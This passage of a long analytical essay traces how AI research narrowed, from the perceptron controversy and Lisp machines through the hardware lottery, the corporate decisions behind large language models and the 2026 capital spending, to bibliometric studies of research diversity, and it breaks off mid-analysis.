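For some tasks, no such setting exists. The simplest example is "exclusive or" (XOR), where a unit must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on, so each weight alone must exceed the threshold. The threshold cannot be below zero, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. The sum of the two weights therefore also exceeds the threshold, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

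In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that perceptrons have similar limits on larger tasks. A perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd number of dark points only if at least one intermediate unit sees the whole image. It also cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece if each unit sees only a small area. Olazaran (1991) goes through the proof of this second limit in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*. It uses a figure in two pieces that becomes one piece if you alter either its left end or its right end, but stays in two if you alter both. For the perceptron to be right, either change alone must push the total above the threshold. No unit sees both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up, and the perceptron wrongly reports that the figure with both changes is in one piece.

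A network with an extra layer can compute XOR. Each input has a weight of 1, the output threshold is 0.5, and a "hidden" unit subtracts 2 from the total when both inputs are on. Researchers had known this since at least 1961, but they had no reliable procedure for training the connections to hidden units. Minsky and Papert proved very little about such multilayer networks. They offered only their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and said that testing this judgement was an important problem.

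Many people nevertheless took Minsky and Papert's book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. Senator (2026) still gives the short version in *Implications for AI Research*, saying that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons after Minsky and Papert showed that perceptrons could not compute XOR. Papert (1988) complained that the standard history cast him in a "romantic story".

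Olazaran interviewed many of the participants and found that the crisis had started before the book. Bernard Widrow's group, which had failed to train multilayer networks, moved to signal processing in the mid-1960s. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network in 1966 and turned to symbolic AI with Shakey, a mobile robot paid for by the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Rosenblatt continued with little support until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

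Money was part of the dispute from the start. Papert later wrote that he and Minsky were partly reacting to the funding and effort going into misleading applications of neural networks. The Office of Naval Research could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA, which had chosen symbolic AI, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. One report that Olazaran cites put ARPA's share of American AI funding at about 75% between 1964 and 1974. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, an adopter that large could determine almost alone which technology wins. Growth in federal science funding also slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget required military research to have direct military relevance. Public agencies made these decisions, so the episode is evidence that concentrated funding can narrow research, but not that commerce does.

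Olazaran's explanation needs some caution, because he assumes from the outset that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, and so he looks for allies, rhetoric and money. His interviews also support a simpler account. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, was unsure what Rosenblatt would have done with more money, and Minsky said there were no good ideas to fund. Three groups had tried to train multilayer networks in the 1960s without much success, so a funder who gave up on them in 1969 was not being unreasonable. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this looks like second-degree path dependence, in which people choose sensibly and later learn that another path was better.

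A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. Much of this work moved into neuroscience and psychology.

The missing training procedure, backpropagation, was also closer than most people knew. It measures the error at the output and works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed. It needs units that respond smoothly, because the error must change gradually as a weight changes. Paul Werbos told Olazaran that as a doctoral student at Harvard, in 1970 or 1971, he took a version of this to Minsky as a way around the conclusions Minsky and Papert had reached. He said Minsky was not interested. Minsky remembered the idea and said he had thought it impractical because it learned slowly and could get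 stuck. Werbos's 1974 thesis applied the method to political forecasting instead.

The revival started with a small meeting that Hinton and Anderson organised in California in 1979. A group of sixteen researchers, mostly at American universities, grew out of this work. In 1986 three of its members, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, published the version of backpropagation that caught on. According to a count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. ARPA, by then renamed DARPA, approved a $33 million programme. Neglect had left the field short of people and money but had not closed it off, since a small group was able to take it up again.

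### Expert systems and Lisp machines

Symbolic AI was having its greatest commercial success at about the same time. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program draws conclusions from them. One early success, R1, configured minicomputers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Senator reports estimates of about $1 billion in investment in 1985 alone. Companies such as Symbolics and Texas Instruments sold workstations designed to run Lisp, the language used in most AI research.

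Lisp machines had many of the features that David found in QWERTY. The machines, language and programs fitted together, and AI students had to learn Lisp or Prolog, a language suited to logic. But Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers at much lower prices, and the makers of Lisp machines couldn't keep up. Increasing returns favoured general-purpose computers instead.

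Expert systems also disappointed buyers. Experts' knowledge was expensive to collect and keep up to date, the programs could not learn, and their answers became unreliable at the edge of what the rules covered. Even a good system often handled only a small part of a professional's job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up little of a doctor's time. Rule-based methods survived mostly as features of databases and other ordinary software.

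Specialised machines and trained staff evidently could not keep a technology in place once customers stopped finding it worth the money. When it collapsed, research funding and commercial investment fell sharply rather than simply moving to rival approaches, and many researchers turned to case-based reasoning, another symbolic method, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one. A disappointment with language models might likewise fail to benefit the approaches that are now neglected.

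Senator compares that boom with the present one by counting paper titles at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In 1980, eight papers had "expert" in the title. Titles mentioning LLMs rose from 2 in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The conference is much larger now, so the 1980 count is not directly comparable with the recent ones, but the rise within two years is striking. He also cites an estimate that corporate AI investment exceeded $252 billion in 2024.

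The comparison is weakest on hardware, as Senator recognises. Manufacturers made Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories. Some of the world's richest companies make today's AI chips, which are part of the general computing infrastructure. A much larger market helped Sun and Apollo defeat the Lisp machine, and the dominant approach to AI now has that advantage.

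### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's early example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a design for a programmable computer. Babbage never built it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered its main ideas a century later, when they had electronics to build them with.

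Software influenced the contest between symbolic AI and neural networks. Lisp and Prolog made it easy to write logical rules but awkward to write a neural network, so most neural network researchers worked in low-level languages. They had no obviously suitable language until Matlab appeared in 1992, and Torch, a machine learning library, followed in 2002. Several parallel computers of the 1980s were designed for logic programs. Engineers also built some chips for neural networks, but these had no consumer market to pay for repeated improvement.

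Hooker's main example is the long delay between the invention of backpropagation and its wide success. Ordinary processors are good at complicated sequences of instructions, but they fetch data through a narrow channel that training a deep network quickly fills. Graphics processors, which manufacturers developed for video games and animation, do the same simple calculation on many numbers at once. In the 2000s researchers found that this also suited neural networks.

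The turning point came in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built to recognise objects in photographs. They trained it on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week, and it won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Hooker notes that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

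The clearest accident in this history is probably that the games industry produced the right chips for AI. AlexNet needed those chips, but it also needed over a million labelled photographs, which nobody had assembled before ImageNet.

Hooker gives capsule networks, a 2017 design for image recognition, as an example of an idea that may have lost out because of hardware. They group units into "capsules" that are meant to track how the parts of an object relate to each other, so that the network can still recognise the object when it turns. Capsules in one layer send their output to capsules in the next layer whose predictions agree with theirs. Hooker cites a 2019 finding by Paul Barham and Michael Isard that these operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and other AI chips. This shows that capsule networks faced a handicap, but not that they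 would have succeeded without it. Hooker says that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### What AI chips do well

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If engineers process many examples together, this becomes one multiplication of two matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes about 2 billion additions and multiplications, but the chip has to move only 3 million numbers, 2 million in and 1 million out. That is over 600 operations per number moved, provided the chip can store each number until its last use.

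This matters because moving numbers is slow compared with doing arithmetic on them. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can do roughly 600 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one from memory. A large matrix multiplication can therefore keep most of the chip busy. A different design that fetches each number, does five operations on it and writes the result back would do only 2.5 operations per number moved, leaving over 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

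Designs also lose speed if each step must wait for the one before. A recurrent network, the usual choice for language before the transformer, reads a passage one word at a time. A transformer can process all the words of a training passage at once, which produces the large matrices that the chips handle best. Capsule networks need many small multiplications and several rounds of comparison between layers, so they run inefficiently on the same chips. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that can use more computing power win in the long run, but the available machines partly determine which methods can use it.

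The calculation still applied to the chips of 2025, because Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, has nearly the same ratio of arithmetic speed to memory speed. But engineers can partly compensate when a model suits the chips poorly. Transformers themselves use the chips inefficiently when they write an answer for one user, because they produce it a piece at a time and do only about two operations for each weight they fetch from memory. Companies get around this by processing many users' requests together. Programming tools have also improved, so researchers can now combine several small operations into one fast routine without writing in the chip's low-level language.

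Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba, a language model design from 2023, is a good recent test of whether an idea can overcome a hardware disadvantage, because it carries information forward through a text somewhat as a recurrent network does. Gu and Dao wrote a routine to make it run fast on graphics processors. In 2024 they reworked the design so that most of the calculation became matrix multiplication, and in 2025 both IBM and Nvidia released models that combine this version with parts of the transformer. A small team could overcome the disadvantage, but partly by changing the design to suit the chip.

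An idea that cannot be adapted in this way may need a new chip. Hooker estimated that developing one typically takes two to three years and costs $30–80 million. That is far more than most university groups can afford, but it is less than a thousandth of the corporate AI investment that Senator reports for 2024. A large company could afford the chip, so the obstacle would be doubt about the idea.

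### Did neural networks have to wait anyway?

For the period up to 1986, the evidence is mostly against the objection that neural networks could not have worked until computers got faster, whatever Minsky, Papert and the funding agencies had done. Papert told Olazaran that the 1986 backpropagation experiments were so small that anybody could have done them in the 1960s without much funding. He was belittling the revival, but his point about the size of the experiments doesn't depend on his motive. Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive, and Yovits agreed that the means were lacking, but they may have been thinking of larger and more useful networks.

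The objection is much stronger for the period after 1986. Backpropagation was public by then and had attracted many researchers, but AlexNet came only 26 years later. By Hooker's figures, microprocessors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. At a thousandth of the speed, AlexNet's six days of training would have taken more than sixteen years. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that parallel hardware for neural networks would probably have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon in those years.

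The best-documented delay from neglect is the twelve years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper. Hooker counts about four decades, starting from a 1963 paper on backpropagation, but that includes a long wait for hardware that more funding for neural networks might not have shortened much. No one knows how far those twelve years set back the eventual success of neural networks. If computing power determined the date, an earlier start might have changed little. But a working method in 1974 might have led to better designs by the time graphics processors arrived, or given chip makers a reason to build parallel hardware sooner.

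Neural networks survived neglect with two kinds of help from outside AI. Some researchers continued their work in psychology and neuroscience, and people who wanted better video games paid for the chips. A neglected direction today might have neither kind of help, particularly if it needs its own hardware, so it matters how much AI research has narrowed since 2017.

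## Which business decisions set the present course?

After AlexNet won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the largest internet companies competed to hire the few people who could train deep neural networks. These companies made their money mainly from advertising, and they had immediate uses for networks that could recognise photographs and speech or predict which advertisement a user would click. They and a few newer companies later made most of the decisions that people now blame or praise for the course AI took. A decision set that course only if there was a real alternative and the choice started feedback that made it hard to undo. It also matters whether a rival would have done the same within a year or two.

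### Internet companies hire the researchers

Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever set up a company that had no product and auctioned it in December 2012. Google won with a bid of $44 million, ahead of Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a small London start-up. A year later Facebook, now Meta, hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for images, to run a new research laboratory. Google bought DeepMind early in 2014, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng of Stanford a few months later.

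The researchers could have stayed at universities, but the companies offered higher pay and more computing power. Each hire made the next one easier, because good researchers wanted to work together. By 2015 Google was using a chip it had designed to run neural networks. The companies still let their staff publish and did not yet push research towards a single product. DeepMind, for example, worked mostly on programs that learned to play games.

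DeepMind's founders later tried to undo the sale. Citing Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) reports that Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion for an independent DeepMind. Their lawyers and bankers tried for three years to get Google to agree, but failed. That sale was hard to reverse, but the wider move from universities to companies didn't depend on it, because with four bidders for three researchers, some company would have hired them.

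### OpenAI takes outside investors

OpenAI began in late 2015 as a non-profit. It opposed the idea that giant corporations must control powerful technology, as Kahn (2019) recalls in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*. Its founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, did not initially plan to buy as much computing power as possible. In one of their early emails, which OpenAI later published, the writer said that the field lacked "key ideas" and that massive clusters of computers mattered less.

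OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The non-profit has raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

In 2017, Musk and OpenAI's other founders discussed creating a for-profit company, though he later sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. They considered giving him a majority interest and four of twelve board seats, with one each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. He also proposed a merger with his car company, Tesla, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

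The talks failed over control and money. Brockman's private notes, quoted in the judge's January 2026 order and reported by Fortune (2026), include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" They also record his fear that Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose". OpenAI answers that Musk had himself used it to benefit his businesses, for example by having its researchers work on Tesla's self-driving program. The notes are relevant to whether Musk was deceived, but they contain little about the direction of research, where both sides wanted far more computing power.

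Microsoft was at first reluctant to back OpenAI. After an OpenAI program beat a professional player of the video game Dota 2 in August 2017, Altman asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for computing worth about $300 million at list prices, according to trial documents reported by PC Gamer. That was more than twice the total OpenAI says it has raised in donations. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google, according to GeekWire. In January 2018 a Microsoft executive was still struggling to find a sponsor inside the company for a larger deal. Sherwood News reports that the executives were sceptical but worried that OpenAI would go to Amazon.

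In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, and capped each early investor's return at 100 times their stake. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power and that it would have to spend billions on computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

*Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019) is an email exchange that became a court exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against Google. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates about the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. He had at first been "highly dismissive" of rivals' efforts but was now "very, very worried", as quoted by Quartz. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted to go ahead. Microsoft was therefore paying to keep up with a competitor before there was a chatbot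 to sell.

Governments or charities could have supplied the money. Altman said in October 2019 that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised, but Fortune (2019) noted that the charity United Way says it raises $4.6 billion a year. Microsoft's first investment was less than a quarter of that, and governments have paid several billion dollars for a single particle accelerator. A public or charitable laboratory could have afforded the models of 2020, though it would have struggled to match what companies spent a few years later.

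The new structure didn't commit OpenAI to language models either. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, lists the robotics, Dota 2, language, safety and policy teams as all belonging to the for-profit side. OpenAI had already published GPT-2, an early large language model, a month before it announced the for-profit company. It later disbanded the robotics team, citing a shortage of training data. The 2019 decision committed OpenAI to scaling and to earning a return on it, and language turned out to be the area where scaling worked and training text was plentiful.

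A court could in principle have reversed the restructuring as late as 2026. Musk asked it to dismantle the for-profit company and direct up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation (Ruwitch, 2026). The jury ruled against him in May (Fortune, 2026). If he had won, OpenAI's ownership would have changed, but several other companies were already selling language models by then.

### Language models go on sale, and Google waits

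OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering selected developers access over the internet, and soon charged them by the amount of text processed. It could have published the parameters, as it had with GPT-2, or kept the model for research. It argued that selling access would pay for research, that few others could run so large a model, and that it could cut off customers who misused it.

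The customers gave OpenAI data as well as revenue. The company collected instructions they had typed, paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, and used the results to train a version that did what users asked. It later trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. The product therefore improved through use, which is one source of increasing returns. But OpenAI's lead was short, because the Israeli company AI21 Labs was selling access to a similar model by August 2021 and the Canadian company Cohere followed within months.

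Google had a capable chatbot at this time but chose not to release it. Its researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, and the company demonstrated a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021. Executives worried that false or offensive answers would damage a company that people trusted for information. Google also had more to lose than a start-up, because a chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements beside search results. This concern about advertising was reasonable, since Google's chief business officer acknowledged in October 2026 that the company earned less from queries in its search engine's AI Mode than from ordinary ones (The Business Times, *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*, 2026).

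Although Google waited, the technology spread outside the company. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and build Meena, left in 2021 and co-founded Character.AI, which released its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, but he left again for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

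### What if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". By one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users within two months. Google, fearing for its search business, declared a "code red" (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). The company released its own chatbot, Bard, the following March and merged its main AI laboratory with DeepMind in April 2023. Microsoft's total investment in OpenAI reached $13 billion by the end of that year, according to the Miami Herald's report on the trial.

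Google's quick reply shows that it needed little technical work to turn its research into a product. Several other companies were close too. Meta had put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, had trained a first version of its model Claude by that summer but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. Developers could already pay OpenAI for a model much like the one behind ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, someone would very probably have released a popular chatbot by the end of 2024.

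The date of ChatGPT's release could still have mattered. BlenderBot 3 and Character.AI did not alarm Google, so its reaction depended on a product good enough to threaten search. If ChatGPT had come out eighteen months later, Google and Meta might have spent that time on a broader range of research and kept publishing it. They might equally have kept scaling language models in private, since both had trained very large ones before ChatGPT's release.

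Once hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot, no company could make them or its investors forget it, and Google and OpenAI have put pressure on each other since. In December 2025 Altman declared his own code red after Google's Gemini 3 outperformed OpenAI's models on independent tests.

### Companies stop publishing their methods

Google published the transformer in 2017, and its rivals built their products on it. In March 2023 OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design, training data and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. The researcher François Chollet blames OpenAI for the secrecy that followed across the industry.

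DeepMind also introduced a stricter internal review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones about generative AI, according to an April 2025 Financial Times report described in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Scientists found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or gave away valuable techniques. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and had changed its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European AI start-up, warned that the restrictions would slow innovation (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025).

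OpenAI faced a related complaint from Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company in 2025. He reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI hesitated to publish studies of AI's effects that might show the technology in a bad light, according to Capacity.

Companies could have kept publishing, as some did. Meta released the parameters of its Llama models, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model along with an account of its training. So secrecy at the leading American companies slowed the spread of methods without stopping it. Any one of them could start publishing again, but it would be helping rivals that gave no help back. Secrecy may also encourage a company to try unusual ideas, because the company can keep more of the reward. University researchers lose the most, because they can no longer see which ideas the best-equipped laboratories have already tested.

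### Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind move people and computers

Meta changed course most sharply. The laboratory LeCun founded there had spent more than a decade mainly on long-range research. Its researchers built the first Llama model, which Meta released in February 2023, but a separate group built the later versions. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. That June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October Meta cut about 600 AI jobs, including some in LeCun's laboratory, but spared the new team building its next language models. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would make decisions faster and give each person more scope. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company that works on world models.

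Meta could have relied on another company's language model. Apple, which also reaches billions of people, agreed in January 2026 to base its assistant on Google's Gemini. But Meta followed OpenAI and Google in seeking to own a leading model, so its decision didn't set the direction, and it now has a product that needs still more hardware. Meta told investors in October 2026 that Muse, its new AI assistant, needed an extremely large amount of computing power, according to the Business Times.

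Reports about OpenAI are more disputed. In the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article from February, ten current and former employees described a shift of resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers there apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and those not working on language models often got none or too few to test their ideas. Teams making image and video models felt neglected, and OpenAI closed some projects unrelated to language models.

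Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this description. He said that long-term, foundational research still took up most of the company's computing and investment, with hundreds of projects that started from researchers' own ideas. Both accounts may be true, because research on language models can also be long-term and foundational, and Chen described its goal as an automated researcher. A company could use most of its computing for such work and still refuse nearly everyone who wanted to try something else.

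Jerry Tworek's departure from OpenAI shows how hard it is to separate commercial pressure from scientific judgement. Tworek, who had been central to the o1 and o3 reasoning models, left in January 2026 to try research he said was "hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without losing what it knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that the leadership had refused his requests for staff and computing power. Others familiar with the dispute said that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's particular approach and thought the existing design more promising. A non-profit with a limited budget might have turned him down for the same reason.

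DeepMind's best-known change concerns AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and earned Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors over the previous year, many of them to projects built around Gemini. *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, published by The Decoder, reports that DeepMind confirmed the moves. Jumper and a colleague had spent part of the year on a team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in writing computer code. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said its strategy of organising teams around single grand challenges had "evolved".

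Some scientists were not alarmed by the breakup of the AlphaFold team. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026), John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won, called the move "not surprising" because DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and had passed that test. Outside groups have reproduced and extended much of the work. Other members of the team moved to genomics, nuclear fusion and drug discovery rather than chatbots.

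Hiring figures do not show a simple retreat from exploratory science either. The data company Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. It also reported a loss in language models and systems that handle images and sound, because specialists in these areas made up 19.2% of the people who left in the past year and 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind was recently hiring about two people for each one who left. If that ratio held all year, about 31 of these specialists joined for every 19 who left, so their number grew. Former staff complain instead about a change of purpose. One engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research laboratory and then had to build products for Google.

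### The spending of 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, mostly for data centres and the chips inside them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compares what each company planned in January with its plans at the end of October:

| Company | Planned in January 2026 | Planned in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
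| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion between July and September, which is 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. In July, Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion, but it lowered the figure because suppliers were late, not because it wanted to buy less.

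Investor expectations helped to start this spending and may yet limit it, as some shareholders would now prefer that the companies paid the money to them instead. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after their investments in the third quarter of 2025, but were $45.2 billion short in the same quarter of 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day at the end of October after its search advertising slowed.

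Debt and long contracts may keep the companies on their present course for longer than their chips do. The Business Times reports record borrowing and trillions of dollars in future obligations, which give companies a strong reason to favour whatever earns revenue soon. The chips are less restrictive because they can train a world model or a protein model as readily as a chatbot, although they are unsuitable for methods that run badly on graphics processors and similar hardware.

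### Which decisions changed the outcome?

The investment OpenAI accepted in 2019 is the best candidate for a turning point. Google had the strongest language technology but also a search business to protect, Microsoft had turned OpenAI down the year before, and donors had given OpenAI only a small fraction of what it wanted. The investment made OpenAI one of the few organisations that had the means to train the largest language models and no existing business to put at risk by selling them. OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, and former employees founded Anthropic. Without the investment, the commercial race would probably have started later and with different leaders.

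Microsoft's 2019 decision to invest in OpenAI had much more influence on who led the industry, and when, than on whether laboratories would scale up transformers. OpenAI's founders had reached a technical judgement about scaling two years earlier, and researchers at Google were acting on it as well. Other companies might also have invested in OpenAI. Microsoft's own executives thought Amazon might step in, and Google had already supplied OpenAI with computers.

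Several other companies were ready to make similar hires to those of 2013 and 2014, and to release a paid interface, within about a year of the companies that did so first. ChatGPT gave the public a popular chatbot perhaps one or two years earlier than they would otherwise have had one, but its larger effect was that Google and Meta changed their plans at nearly the same time. The later secrecy, Meta's reorganisation and the spending of 2026 were mostly responses to the resulting competition. Each company had a reason to follow once the others had acted, so a different choice by any one of them would have changed little. But together these later decisions moved more people and money than the earlier ones, and they probably did more to narrow the range of research that companies support.

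## Has AI research become narrower, and did companies cause it?

Two large studies of published papers find that around 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, AI research stopped becoming more diverse and computer science as a whole began to concentrate on fewer subjects. It is much harder to show that companies caused either change. Universities still write most AI papers, so the field as a whole could go on studying many other subjects while companies concentrated on language models.

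### Measuring diversity

Researchers usually sort papers into topics and check how evenly the topics share the papers. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, turns this into one number. It is 0 if every topic has the same number of papers and close to 1 if nearly all the papers are on one topic out of many. To calculate it, rank the topics from smallest to largest, multiply each topic's papers by its rank and add up the results. Then:

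Gini = 2 × (this sum) ÷ (number of topics × number of papers) − (number of topics + 1) ÷ (number of topics)

Suppose a small field publishes 100 papers a year on four topics:

| | Smallest topic | Second smallest | Second largest | Largest topic | Sum of rank × papers | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier year | 12 | 20 | 22 | 46 | 302 | 0.26 |
| Later year | 8 | 19 | 22 | 51 | 316 | 0.33 |

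For the earlier year, the Gini is 604 ÷ 400 − 5 ÷ 4, or 0.26. In the later year, five papers have moved from the two smallest topics to the largest, and the Gini is 0.33. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same rise for computer science between 2017 and 2025. It uses a long list of keywords instead of four topics, so the example gives only a rough idea of the size of the change.

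The Gini measures balance, not the number of topics. If the smallest topic in the later year disappeared and its eight papers went to the next smallest, the Gini would fall to 0.19, because the formula counts only topics that still have papers. The Gini can also rise as a field gains options. *LAND* (2026) examines datasets for neuromorphic computing, which imitates the nervous system. That field had only one public dataset until 2015, so its Gini was zero. By 2025 it had risen to 0.65, although researchers had far more datasets to choose from.

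*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) uses several measures of topic diversity. The Rao–Stirling index accounts for how different the topics are. For each pair of topics, it multiplies their shares of the papers by the distance between them, then adds up the results. Topics count as close if the same papers often discuss both. Weitzman's measure adds up the distances in a family tree of topics and ignores the number of papers, so a topic that hardly anyone studies can count as much as a popular one.

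### What changed around 2017

Klinger and colleagues first circulated their study in 2020. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before peer review, and picked out about 115,000 on AI. They then used a program to group words that occurred together in the abstracts into several hundred topics.

Balance and the Rao–Stirling index both rose strongly after 2012, levelled off from 2017 and may have fallen slightly by 2020. AI research therefore became more diverse in the early years of deep learning, as people applied the new methods to images, language, security and health. Diversity then stagnated even though the field was growing so fast that about 60% of the AI papers dated from after 2018. The most popular topics began to take a larger share. Topics also moved closer together. In a network that links topics appearing in the same papers,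 the average path between two topics shortened from 5.8 steps in 2013–2016 to 5.2 in 2019–2020.

Lu and colleagues studied a much larger field, using 7.2 million computer science papers published in English between 1990 and 2025. They took the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, those frequent in that abstract but rare in others, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each year. It stayed flat through the rise of the web, the smartphone and the first years of deep learning, then began to climb in 2017. Citations also became more unequal, with their Gini rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly.

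This is good evidence that computer science has narrowed, but weaker evidence that AI has. Over the same eight years, AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55%. Attention could have become more concentrated because people left databases and networking for AI, even if AI research was as varied as ever.

Abstracts can also share words without sharing ideas. A paper on classifying X-rays and a paper on translating contracts may both mention transformers, which makes their abstracts look more alike even though the problems have little in common. Many researchers now use language models to help write their abstracts, which may make the wording more uniform. This cannot explain a rise in similarity that began in 2017, but it could exaggerate the rise in the last few years.

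### Are people and ideas running out elsewhere?

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. For each year, they labelled each author as working in AI, systems or theory, based on where most of the author's papers that year fell. They counted 918,862 changes of label, and 53.81% of them were moves into AI. At most the remaining 46.19% were moves out of AI, so moves in exceeded moves out by at least 70,000.

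But AI gained people in every year from 1990 onwards, including the years after the market for expert systems collapsed, so recent commercial demand can't be the only reason. The category is also broad enough to include fuzzy logic, medical images and QR codes, so a move into "AI" isn't necessarily a move towards language models.

Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career, which is doubtful. They find that researchers are most likely to move at "age 31.8", but their supplement defines age as years since an author's first paper. Someone who has published for over thirty years is more likely to be an established professor than a young recruit to a company laboratory.

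Their most alarming claim is that each breakthrough exhausts its ideas faster than the last. They count a noun as an idea once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after it has failed this test for three years in a row. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, and fell back each time. They divided the years at 2012 and 2017 and fitted the number of living ideas in each period to this curve:

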